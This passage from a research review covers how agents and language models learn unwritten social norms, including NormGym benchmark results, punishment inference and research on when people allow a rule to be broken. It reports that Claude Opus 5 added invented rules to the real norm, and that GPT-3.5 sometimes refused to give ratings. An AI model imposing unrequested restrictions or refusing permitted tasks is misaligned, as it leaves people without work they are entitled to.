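The norms benefited the group. With all five in force, the agents' total reward kept rising and few orchards dried up, while without them the orchards dried up quickly. Most of this benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. Leaving apples alone where few remained had little effect, possibly because the agents gave up about as many apples as they saved for later.

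### When members are replaced

A community's norms last only if newcomers learn them before the experienced members leave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents, two in each role, that had limited lifespans and staggered ages. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer took over its role with only a 5% belief in each norm.

Prohibitions survived easily, even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn them from all five other agents. Obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer could learn its role's duties from only one other agent, and that agent was an unreliable example. These agents sampled a new set of norms every 10 steps. If an agent was 50% sure of an obligation that took 20 steps to fulfil, it would have to draw that obligation twice in a row, which happens 25% of the time. Otherwise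 it would not finish, and anyone watching would see no sign of a duty. Even agents that had once known the obligations eventually stopped believing in them.

In the last experiment, three agents started without knowing any norms. Each gave each of the 68 candidate norms a 5% probability, and so began by obeying about three at random. When one agent happened to obey a norm, the others took this as evidence for it and became more likely to obey it themselves. The researchers tracked agreement with two averages. If one agent is 95% sure of a norm and the other two are 5% sure, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 35% but the geometric mean is only 13%, so the geometric mean is high only when all three agents believe in the norm. For the most successful norms, the arithmetic mean rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply.

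This shows that a group can settle on shared norms without punishment or discussion. It is a limited test of whether disagreeing groups converge, because the agents began with identical beliefs and came to differ only by chance. Groups that start with opposite convictions might behave differently. The plot also includes only norms that ended with at least 95% belief, so it does not show how many others failed to catch on.

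### Rules written as formulas

The farmers' unpaid debts show why a learner needs to distinguish trying from succeeding. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz had faced the same problem with a single agent. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), they infer norms as formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds the time operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A formula can therefore express a rule such as "always keep vacuuming until the room is clean", and a person can read and correct it.

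Their system searches for short formulas that the observed agent follows much better than an agent acting at random would. This comparison rules out formulas that are true whatever anyone does. The system measures how badly an agent breaks a formula by the violation cost, which is the smallest number of moments one would have to ignore for the rest of the behaviour to satisfy the formula, with later moments counting for less.

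In one test, an agent always tried to reach a good state but had only a 1% chance of success at each attempt. When the system considered only what happened, it found the correct formula, "always good", in 2 of 20 searches and settled on a formula that nothing could satisfy in the other 18. When it considered what the agent was trying to do, it found the correct formula in all 20. Similarly, a newcomer that judged farmers by whether they chased the cleaner, rather than whether they caught up, might have learned that the farmers owed payment.

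The system never recovered the vacuuming rule above, but found "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", which are simpler and, according to the paper, fit the robot's behaviour at least as well. This is a reasonable result, but these formulas could require different behaviour from the vacuuming rule in a new situation, such as when someone else offers to clean. The search also took about nine hours for a world with only 77 possible states. The paper acknowledges that IRL could probably have learned suitable rewards faster in both tests.

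Norms can also conflict. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), the learner is given the norms and infers their relative importance. It chooses the weights under which an agent that minimised its weighted total of violations would act most like the observed agent. In the demonstration, an agent on a three-by-three grid is trying to reach a corner, but the direct route crosses a square it should avoid. Whether the agent takes the detour indicates how much weight it gives to avoiding that square.

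Scheutz and Little point out that a machine with explicit norms like these can cite them to justify what it did. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents share this advantage, since their norms are also readable rules.

### Rules nobody made and rules nobody wants

An agent that presumes that norms exist will sometimes mistake a coincidence for a rule, and in a group the mistake can spread. In the fruit example, a fourth person walking on would raise the newcomer's belief from 84% to 96%, past the threshold for obeying. The newcomer would then leave the fruit alone too, and the next newcomer would count this as a fifth piece of evidence, although it adds no independent information. If the first four people had only been in a hurry, the village would be starting to adopt a rule it did not have before.

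The simulated groups that started without norms developed their own. Among the most common were "don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty", apparently in 8 of the 13 runs, and "don't move while facing east", apparently in 6. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute such rules to the built-in penalty for violations, which makes agents obey whatever norms they have come to believe in. They expect agents to develop more useful norms if they choose strategically which ones to follow. They also cite research suggesting that pointless rules can help keep a system of norms stable, a view that Wynn and colleagues share. The rule about facing east seems to bring the agents little benefit, though greetings and dress codes may have this stabilizing effect.

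Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt (2024), in *Social norms as an interactive process*, tested the underlying assumption more directly. They simulated 50 agents, split equally among five tastes in how much to drink. How much each agent drank depended on both its own taste and what it took to be the norm. In some simulations, agents assumed that others drank purely as they wished, while in the rest they correctly assumed that everyone was partly conforming.

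At moderate and high levels of conformity, the agents with the correct assumption were worse at inferring what others wanted. They were right to allow for conformity, but each also assumed that everyone else saw the same norm it did, and this second assumption led them astray. Each agent interpreted new behaviour in light of its existing belief, so small differences in whom agents happened to meet early on grew into large errors. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents similarly assume that the others already know the norms.

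People make similar mistakes. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately disagree with a norm but wrongly believe that few others do. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) describes groups whose members at first hold back and then mistake their shared passivity for a norm. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) recounts a study by Prentice and Miller in which most students privately opposed heavy drinking but thought their peers favoured it, and drank more than they were comfortable with. Within a few months, the men's private attitudes tended to move towards the supposed norm.

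On Bicchieri's account, a newcomer who inferred a drinking norm among these students would be right, because the students had the expectations that sustain a norm. But the newcomer would be wrong to conclude that they wanted it. Conduct cannot reveal whether they did, because people who support a rule and people who reluctantly obey it both comply. Asking them privately could reveal it, and their answers might change the norm itself. As *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) notes, the economist Timur Kuran showed that regimes resting on such misperceptions can collapse suddenly once people learn how many others dissent.

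The choice between thresholding and sampling affects how long a mistaken rule survives. Agents that use thresholding never test a rule once they have accepted it, so a group could keep a mistaken one indefinitely. Agents that use sampling occasionally act without the rule, and when one of them picks the fruit, everyone else's belief in the rule falls. But the same lapses destroyed the real obligations in the experiment with limited lifespans. A designer might reduce this problem by having agents experiment with rules between tasks, so that they don't abandon an obligation halfway through. Sanctions would help more, since they rarely occur by coincidence and so give a learner evidence of a norm, as in the tests that Li and colleagues run in *NormGym*.

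### Has the method scaled?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner sees everything the others do, knows what they want and has a list that includes every norm it needs to learn. A care robot would lack these advantages. The knowledge of what people want would probably be the hardest to replace, since residents who ignore the biscuits may be following a rule or may dislike biscuits. The learner also needs far more computation per step than systems that learn by trial and error.

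The most direct extension uses real records but fewer norms. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024) used data from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don to simulate doctors. The agents had to learn two protocols, one requiring three standard diagnostic tests and the other requiring senior and assistant doctors to attend regular teaching sessions. Each run mixed these with six false norms from a pool of 30. To prevent "silly" norms, the researchers had agents try out the norms they had inferred and adjust their beliefs according to how well those norms worked. The agents learned both protocols without becoming confident of any false norm.

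However, the simulation rewarded agents for following the two real protocols and penalised them for violations. Agents could therefore find out whether a norm was real by trying it out, which they could not do if breaking the rule had no consequences they could observe. The experiment also used eight candidate norms at a time instead of 68, so it does not show that the method copes with more norms.

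Someone also has to write the candidate norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, observes that designers often have to write explicit norms by hand, which limits how far such systems can scale, and that logic-based methods struggle in large and uncertain environments. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the missing prior by judging which norms are plausible, or could check whether an action complies with a norm stated in ordinary language. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms in their own words and vote on them, instead of choosing from a fixed list. This removes the limit on which norms they can express, but they no longer infer norms through an explicit Bayesian calculation.

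## Language-model agents in communities with unknown rules

Unlike the newcomer that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed, a language model doesn't need a list of candidate norms. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether language models can work out an unfamiliar rule from what a community does and what it punishes.

### A café with a hidden rule

NormGym is a grid world with six to ten agents. A language model controls the newcomer, and planning programs control the others. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and at each step it moves one square or waits. One hidden norm applies to everyone. When an agent breaks it, a red X appears on that agent for one step, and all the others can see it. Reaching a goal adds 10 points and breaking the norm subtracts 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

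The 50 norms belong to four families.

| Family | Norms | What the norm governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent may go | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may move | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | How agents line up | The queue goes two steps right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a shared resource | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

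In the first phase, the newcomer spends 200 steps in a café. At each step it can revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. In the second phase, the newcomer can no longer change its statement. It plays three rounds in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. The researchers arrange each round so that the shortest route breaks the norm. If the norm forbids using the bottom door, for example, they place the newcomer close to that door.

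The main measure, joint success, is the percentage of rounds in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation. Measuring only goals or only violations would reward the wrong behaviour. A planning program that ignored the norm reached every goal but broke the norm in every round. By contrast, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning waited on about 55% of steps and never moved at all in about a fifth of rounds.

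### Why the rules are arbitrary

A language model that joins the back of an ordinary queue might only be repeating what its training text contained about queues. It could not have learned from that text that a particular café's queue bends two steps to the right, so it has to learn this from the community.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines a silly rule as one that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person obeys it. The people who follow it may still care about it a great deal. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, and they smoke the feathers as well as the shafts. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that applied inverse reinforcement learning to these men's behavior might keep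 only the steps that make an arrow fly, and it would then be breaking Awá norms. The other men mocked one man who broke these norms by making longer arrows with bright feathers.

Silly rules may persist because they let members learn how many others punish violations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents in which members benefit from staying only if more than half of them punish violations. Suppose a member estimates that 60% of the others are punishers, based on the equivalent of only two observations (1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers). Seeing one bystander ignore a violation lowers the estimate to 1.2 / 3, or 40%, so leaving looks sensible. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, the member can watch many bystanders before much is at stake.

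When the researchers made members less confident in this way, about 75% of the groups with that many silly rules lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members remaining. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When punishers really had become a minority, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. These results held only when the rules were little burden to enforce. In groups whose members already had good evidence about how many punishers there were, burdensome silly rules just drove members away.

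In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated foragers that had to learn to avoid a berry that poisoned them only after a delay. The foragers learned this better when other agents punished anyone who ate it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further, apparently because it gave agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules in general.

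A machine still needs to tell silly rules from important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that silly rules can vary between communities for no reason, while important ones probably vary only when something causes them to. When obeying every rule would be too difficult or harmful, the machine should break the silly ones first. For example, a care robot helping to evacuate a building should ignore a rule about which way the queue bends.

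### How the models did

The table gives joint success in percent. The first five columns of figures are for the café and the last is for unfamiliar places.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
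| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| People, best attempt at each of 25 norms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The models failed mostly because they didn't know the norm, and rarely because the tasks were hard. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% for reaching its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Four smaller models with public weights scored between 0% and 3.3%. The three large models did only somewhat worse in new places, so they had learned more than a safe route through the café.

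Each model had only one learning period per norm, so the 11-point gap between the top two may be partly luck. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

The human figure reflects only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms, so each norm received about four attempts. If every attempt had a 41% chance of complete success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). A typical participant may therefore have done no better than Claude Opus 5. The figure does show that the tasks were solvable, which is what Li and colleagues recruited people to check.

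### Learning from one's own mistakes

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) divide normative competence into three abilities: detecting sanctions, attributing them to the behaviour that provoked them, and adjusting one's own behaviour. NormGym suggests that today's models are weakest at attribution, especially when someone else is sanctioned.

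Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score, at every step, how closely each model's stated belief matched the real norm. Thirty people who checked a sample agreed with 70% of the scores. Beliefs improved most after a model broke the norm itself, less after it saw others break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The stronger models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps and barely after that, although the models kept breaking the norm and seeing the red X.

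In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a red X. In NormGym every violation draws a red X, so any one of those moves disproved the belief. Even if only one violation in ten drew a red X, the chance of all 173 going unmarked would be about one in 80 million. The model kept its belief until step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

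Limited memory doesn't explain this. The model could see only its ten most recent steps and a few older ones that involved sanctions, but about 30 of the 173 moves would have fallen within an average ten-step window. But the way the test presents evidence may explain part of the general pattern. According to Li and colleagues, the prompts highlight a sanction against the newcomer in text, and the memory of recent steps includes it too. The prompts don't give sanctions against others the same emphasis, and the model may have to notice the red X in a picture. Repeating the test with everyone's sanctions described in the same words would show how much of the difference remains.

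Most people who did the task said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own. Watching others matters for a care robot, because one that learns only from the reprimands it receives has to disturb a resident for almost every lesson.

Designers can build the missing inference into an agent. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave simulated agents a shared record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, labeled as disapproval if it did and approval if it didn't. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would approve of an action, and has a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. In two games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each agent is tempted to leave the work to others,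 groups of these agents cooperated and earned more. If other agents had been in a position to punish the 173 moves, this record would have held at least 173 approvals.

Treating silence as approval works only where people readily punish. Vinitsky and colleagues compare their sanctions to drivers honking at each other, and in that comparison a driver within earshot who doesn't honk is counted as approving. In a care home, where staff let many breaches pass, a robot that treated silence this way would conclude that almost everything was allowed. The method also amplifies early chance patterns, so a group can settle on a norm that serves it worse than another would have.

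### What a punishment shows

A honk may be a reprimand or a warning of danger. Even a clear reprimand may mean either that the act was wrong or that the person punishing it is biased or selfish. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers weigh these explanations together by treating punishment as an action that someone chose and using inverse planning to infer both how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher.

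In an invented example, a care home manager cancels a carer's weekend off for humming in the corridor. A fair manager would do this 90% of the time if humming were wrong and 5% of the time if it weren't. An unfair manager would do it 70% of the time either way. Three employees with different starting beliefs each see this happen four times and apply Bayes' rule.

| Employee's starting view | Humming is wrong: before | After | Manager is fair: before | After |
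|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the manager, unsure about humming | 50% | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| Disapproves of humming, unsure about the manager | 90% | 97% | 50% | 71% |
| Sees no harm in humming, unsure about the manager | 10% | 29% | 50% | 21% |

The first two employees end up agreeing about humming. The third still thinks it is probably harmless and now distrusts the manager, although all three saw the same events and reasoned correctly from them.

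Radkani and colleagues tested people with made-up acts such as "daxing", so that nobody would already have an opinion of them. In the first study, 358 people rated how wrong an act was and what motivated an authority, before and after learning how the authority had responded. Punishment made the act seem more wrong, especially when the story described the authority as caring about justice. If people already knew that the act was harmless, punishment mainly made the authority look biased and less concerned with justice. In a second study, people learned more from punishment by the offender's ally than by a competitor, which makes sense because an ally has a reason to be lenient.

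The researchers fitted their model to the first study and used it to predict the results of two more. Its predictions of how people would change their minds about wrongness correlated at 0.87 with the actual changes, compared with about 0.70 for simpler models that used only the punishment's costs and benefits. Its predictions of how selfish the authority would seem to people were less accurate (0.65).

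In a final experiment, participants saw an authority harshly punish daxing four days in a row. Those who initially thought daxing was wrong and those who initially trusted the authority came to agree, like the first two employees. But those who initially thought daxing was harmless remained about two points away, on a seven-point scale, from those who initially thought it was wrong. These two groups also came to disagree about the authority, though neither had firm views about it at first.

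A robot that gave every reprimand the same weight would mistake a manager's grudges for house rules. To avoid this, it would need to record who punished whom and allow some probability that the punisher was being unfair. But it would also need a starting belief about the punisher, and the case of the third employee shows how much can depend on that belief.

### Habits that look like rules

A newcomer also has to distinguish what a community enforces from what its members happen to do. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. Nobody received a red X for lacking the habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which both forbade using a door. In one of these, it took the pauses as signs of a rule about queueing and right of way.

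This test probably overstates the model's ability, because the researchers chose norms that it already handled perfectly. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% were additions that the real norm neither contained nor implied. For a queue that bends left, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Such additions barely lower joint success, since an agent that obeys five invented rules along with the real one can still reach its goals. A care robot with the same tendency would work under restrictions that nobody had asked for.

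Wynn and colleagues found much more indiscriminate copying in a community that debates exam questions. A small language model joins two established members, who share their answers only if its message follows a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response." A record of the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, even when a much stronger model did the writing. The newcomer did better with an added component that compares its draft with the members' messages and edits the draft to match.

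The researchers then gave individual members quirks that the community didn't enforce. The better a system followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied. One system wrote down a "norm" that combined the required symbol with three irrelevant markers. Components that focused on sanctions copied fewer quirks, but still copied some.

Preschoolers also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but studies that Wynn and colleagues cite found that children copy less when they lose something by doing so. The researchers tested the models in the same way, by limiting messages to 200 words and introducing quirks that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. The models had information about the limit but mostly kept copying. The best model's accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half, though the limit itself may have caused some of the drop.

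The two communities give different feedback, which could explain the different results. In NormGym, a red X appears on the offender straight after the offending move. In the debates, the newcomer learns only that something in its whole message was unacceptable. To find out what, it would have to drop one habit at a time and see whether the other participants still answered. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask whether the community would have refused a message if it had lacked one particular feature.

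### Can training help?

Li and colleagues tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the missing ability. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. The model practised one of four exercises, each based on a record of what had happened so far.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise: before | After | Joint success in NormGym |
|---|---|---|---|
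| No training | – | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the exercises, but little of this carried over to the community. With 17 norms and three rounds each, 13.7% is seven successful rounds out of 51. When asked, the model trained only to judge others could tell permitted moves from forbidden ones about 80% of the time, but this training did not help it as a newcomer, when nobody prompted it to make that judgment. After training, the models' beliefs still hardly changed in response to what others did. A larger model might benefit more, since this one had trouble even reaching its goals.

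### How a real community differs

NormGym's norms never change, and its sanctions are immediate, public and always correct, so the absence of a sanction is far more informative than it is among people. In the earlier example of the television channel, a robot that was 84% sure of the norm would need to see six unscolded breaches before its confidence fell below 5%, whereas in NormGym one would be enough. Models that overlook such strong evidence would probably do worse with the weaker evidence available among people. Settling on a belief after 50 steps would also harm their performance more if the norm later changed.

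The neighbours follow scripts, so they can't explain a rule, make allowances for a beginner or answer a question. A new care worker would rely on that kind of testimony and advice, so the scores may understate what a language model could learn in a real workplace.

The newcomer cannot punish anyone either. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents will have to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with a business that flouts the law, because otherwise people who deal mainly with AI agents will have less reason to behave well. Agents would then also have to learn how to punish violations, since *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that the informal rules for doing so vary substantially between societies.

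Predicting punishment also differs from judging whether it is deserved. Hadfield and colleagues take Adam Smith's impartial spectator as their model. This imagined observer helps people avoid conduct that merits blame, even if nobody would blame them. NormGym doesn't test whether agents can judge what merits blame. One of its allocation norms allows agents to share a marked area only with members of their own group. A newcomer earns a full score for obeying this norm, although it would be segregation in a human community.

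## How people and machines decide when a rule may be broken

Residents of a care home are queueing for soup. One who has already been served walks to the front to ask for a spoon, and nobody minds. The home has no written exception for spoons, and most of the people waiting have probably never thought about one. They can still tell at once that asking for a spoon is acceptable and that going to the front for a second bowl would not be.

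In NormGym, an agent that broke a queueing norm would receive a red X whatever its reason. A care robot that enforced rules this strictly would send the resident to the back of the queue while the soup went cold. The robot could learn common exceptions from examples, but it would eventually meet a case unlike any of them. People seem to handle such cases partly by reasoning, and psychologists have studied two forms of this reasoning. Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Virtual bargaining means working out what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate.

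### What if everyone felt free to do that?

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested universalization with a story about a lake where 20 people on holiday go fishing. A new hook lets each of them catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, the fish population doesn't suffer, but if more than seven do, the population collapses by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

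The researchers call this a threshold problem, because the act harms no one until enough people do it. It is a good test because simpler kinds of moral reasoning give John no reason to avoid the new hook. His fishing does not change anyone else's catch, and the community has no rule against the hook. Robbery would not work as a test, because a single robbery already does harm, and people can see why it is wrong without imagining many people doing it.

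About 600 people each judged one of two versions. In the first, the others have enough fish and no interest in the hook, and 76% of participants said John could use it. In the second, all the others would like to use the hook but hold back because they worry about the fish, and only 44% said John could use it. John's act has the same effect in both versions, but only in the second would the others join him if they all felt free to.

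The words "felt free to" matter because not everyone who feels free to do something will do it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but that doesn't make dentistry wrong. Everyone is already free to become a dentist, and few people want to.

Participants might instead have inferred a norm, because twenty people who want something and leave it alone look like they are following one, as the villagers who walked past the fruit did. The researchers therefore wrote a version in which the others would like to use the hook but are committed to traditional fishing and don't know that the fish could run out. In this version, 51% of participants accepted John's act when the lake had a threshold, and 93% did when it had none. The others show the same restraint in both cases, so an inferred norm can't explain the difference.

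In another version, John owns a tour boat and would profit from a new engine oil that kills the fish if too many people use it. He would lose nothing if the fish died out. Participants still accepted his using the oil more often when nobody else wanted it (71%) than when everyone did (42%). They were evidently thinking about everyone who uses the lake, and not just about whether John's plan would defeat itself if others copied it. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant understand universalization as the second question.

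The researchers turned the idea into a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is how well things go for everyone if nobody does the act, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people do it. τ sets how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgement, and β sets how readily someone accepts the act when there is no difference. Suppose τ is 4, β is −2, and a collapse lowers utility from 0 to −1. If the lake can support seven users and five people are interested, the probability of accepting John's act is 88%. If ten are interested, the probability is 12%. If the lake can support 12 users, the probability is 88% even with ten interested.

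To test this, Levine and colleagues asked 350 people about six different numbers of interested fishers, on lakes with a lower or a higher threshold. Of these participants, 55% always accepted the act and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers mainly when the number of interested fishers passed the lake's threshold, as the formula predicts. The researchers fitted the formula only to this group. It fitted better when they replaced the idealised utilities with other participants' estimates of how badly things would go, which suggests that people were thinking about the consequences they expected.

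Universalization therefore describes the judgments of about a quarter to a third of the adults in these experiments. Some of those who always objected may have been judging by ordinary consequences, since about 15% of the separate group thought that even one person using the hook would make things worse.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued that people learn to universalize only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy. The researchers asked 191 children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that he and other children walk home on. In one story, nobody else wants a rock. In the other, all the children want one but leave the rocks alone to keep the path intact. In their answers to the first story they heard, children were more likely to say Jimmy could take a rock if no one else wanted one, and age made no measurable difference.

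The evidence from children is weaker than the adult results. Among children who heard both stories, 79% gave the same answer to each, 14% changed their answer in the predicted direction and 6% in the opposite direction. The children also were not given a version without a threshold, so some of them may simply have inferred a rule from the others' restraint.

### Cutting the queue

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews work in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people whether someone could cut in line at a deli, an airport or a single-occupancy bathroom. The researchers varied how much that person would gain and how long the others would have to wait. Participants also answered questions about the consequences. Their judgements were most closely tied to their answers about how bad things would be if people were always allowed to cut in for that reason.

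The finding fits the example of the forgotten spoon. If everyone who had forgotten a spoon went to the front, the others would wait a few seconds longer, but there would be no queue left if everyone who wanted more soup did the same. The finding is a correlation, though, and the causation could run the other way, because someone who already disapproves of an act may be quick to predict that it would end badly.

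### What would they agree to?

Universalization suits acts that many people might want to do, but other exceptions depend on one person's consent. In a story from a separate set of experiments by Levine and colleagues, a stranger offers a man a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away. Accepting would break the rule that only owners may decide what happens to their property, but Le Pargneux reports that many participants thought the man could accept. They thought so more often when the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour, and when the story described the neighbour as reasonable. They also thought it better to share the money with the neighbour than to give it to charity, which is hard to explain if they cared only about doing the most good.

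People reason similarly when they have something to gain or lose. In a lottery game, players could destroy another player's ticket without permission, which released extra tickets. Most participants thought it was best to destroy the ticket and split the extra ones with its owner, rather than leave the ticket alone, keep all the extra tickets, or give a third player extra tickets that were worth more.

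Le Pargneux distinguishes a demanding kind of virtual bargaining, in which people imagine a conversation with offers and counter-offers, from a minimal kind, in which they think only of an outcome both sides would accept, such as an even split. The evidence so far, including these experiments, supports only the minimal kind.

Children understand early that agreement can release someone from an obligation. In an experiment by Kachel and colleagues, three- and five-year-olds agreed to play a game with a puppet, which later left. The children protested least, and were least likely to say the puppet deserved a scolding, when it had asked to leave and they had agreed.

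### When is it worth thinking harder?

A carer who simulated a negotiation before every act would get little done. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether people save the harder kinds of thinking for cases where more is at stake. They gave each of 200 people one of two stories. In one, an urgent-care doctor faces a queue of ten patients, and the first in line is never the sickest. The patients' symptoms range from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. In the other story, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue.

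Participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it. The researchers asked language models, including GPT-4, the same questions.

| Act | People, low stakes | People, high stakes | GPT-4, low stakes | GPT-4, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
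| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Higher stakes made people more willing to break both rules. When the offer was $5 million, a distinct group said Hank should give his neighbours half, the even split that virtual bargaining predicts. When it was $50,000, answers were more spread out, and many people suggested giving only enough to cover the damage.

GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction, but when the researchers asked it whom the doctor should treat first, it always named the first person in line. Mixtral 8x7B rated the medical story similarly whatever the stakes. GPT-3.5 often misunderstood the stories or refused to give a rating. All three models are long out of date.

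The ratings do not prove that people switched from one way of thinking to another. Someone who always subtracted a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, as in the formula that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketched, would also break it more readily as the benefits grew. Trujillo and colleagues looked for switching more directly. According to Le Pargneux, they varied the stakes in the property story and fitted a model to the answers. About a third of participants always followed the rule, a third always used virtual bargaining, and a third switched between the two. Wu and colleagues suggest testing people under time pressure, which should make them rely more on rules if people follow rules to save effort.

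### Agreement as the ideal

*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, combines these findings into one theory. Contractualism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which morality consists of what people would agree to. The ideal way to settle a conflict of interests would be for everyone affected to negotiate, but people rarely have the time. According to the theory, known as RRC, they instead use easier methods that usually come close to the same result, and choose among them by balancing accuracy against effort.

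People can save effort in two ways. Instead of meeting to negotiate, they can imagine the negotiation or reuse an earlier result. They can also settle many cases at once by agreeing on a rule or on how much each person's welfare should count. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) combines the two as follows.

| What people settle | By negotiating | By imagining a negotiation | By reusing an earlier result |
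|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Everyone affected meets | Virtual bargaining | Following a precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency sets priorities | Asking what an act would imply about how much one values someone | Applying fixed welfare weights |
| A rule | A legislature debates | Universalization | Following a known rule |

From the top left to the bottom right, the methods take less effort but stray further from the ideal. On this view, rules and welfare weights, which philosophers usually treat as rivals, are two shortcuts to the same goal. This also explains how rules can change. Someone who sees a rule as a stored agreement can reconsider the bargaining behind it when circumstances are unusual. For example, a driver might reasonably conclude that a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" permits an ordinary car carrying a doctor to the emergency, but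 not an ambulance whose driver is paying a social visit.

Both papers define the ideal agreement using a solution from the mathematician John Nash. Each person's gain is how much better off they are with the agreement than without it, and the Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains. Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the product is zero because the first person gains nothing, and so would have no reason to agree. Splitting the tokens evenly gives gains of $5 and $10, which is a smaller total, $15, but the largest possible product, 50.

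### Choosing a method

For an AI system, Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose choosing the method m that makes this as large as possible:

expected value of [gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × … × gain of person N − C(m, x)]

Here x is the arrangement the method leads to, and C measures the resources it uses, including computing time and the effort of asking people questions.

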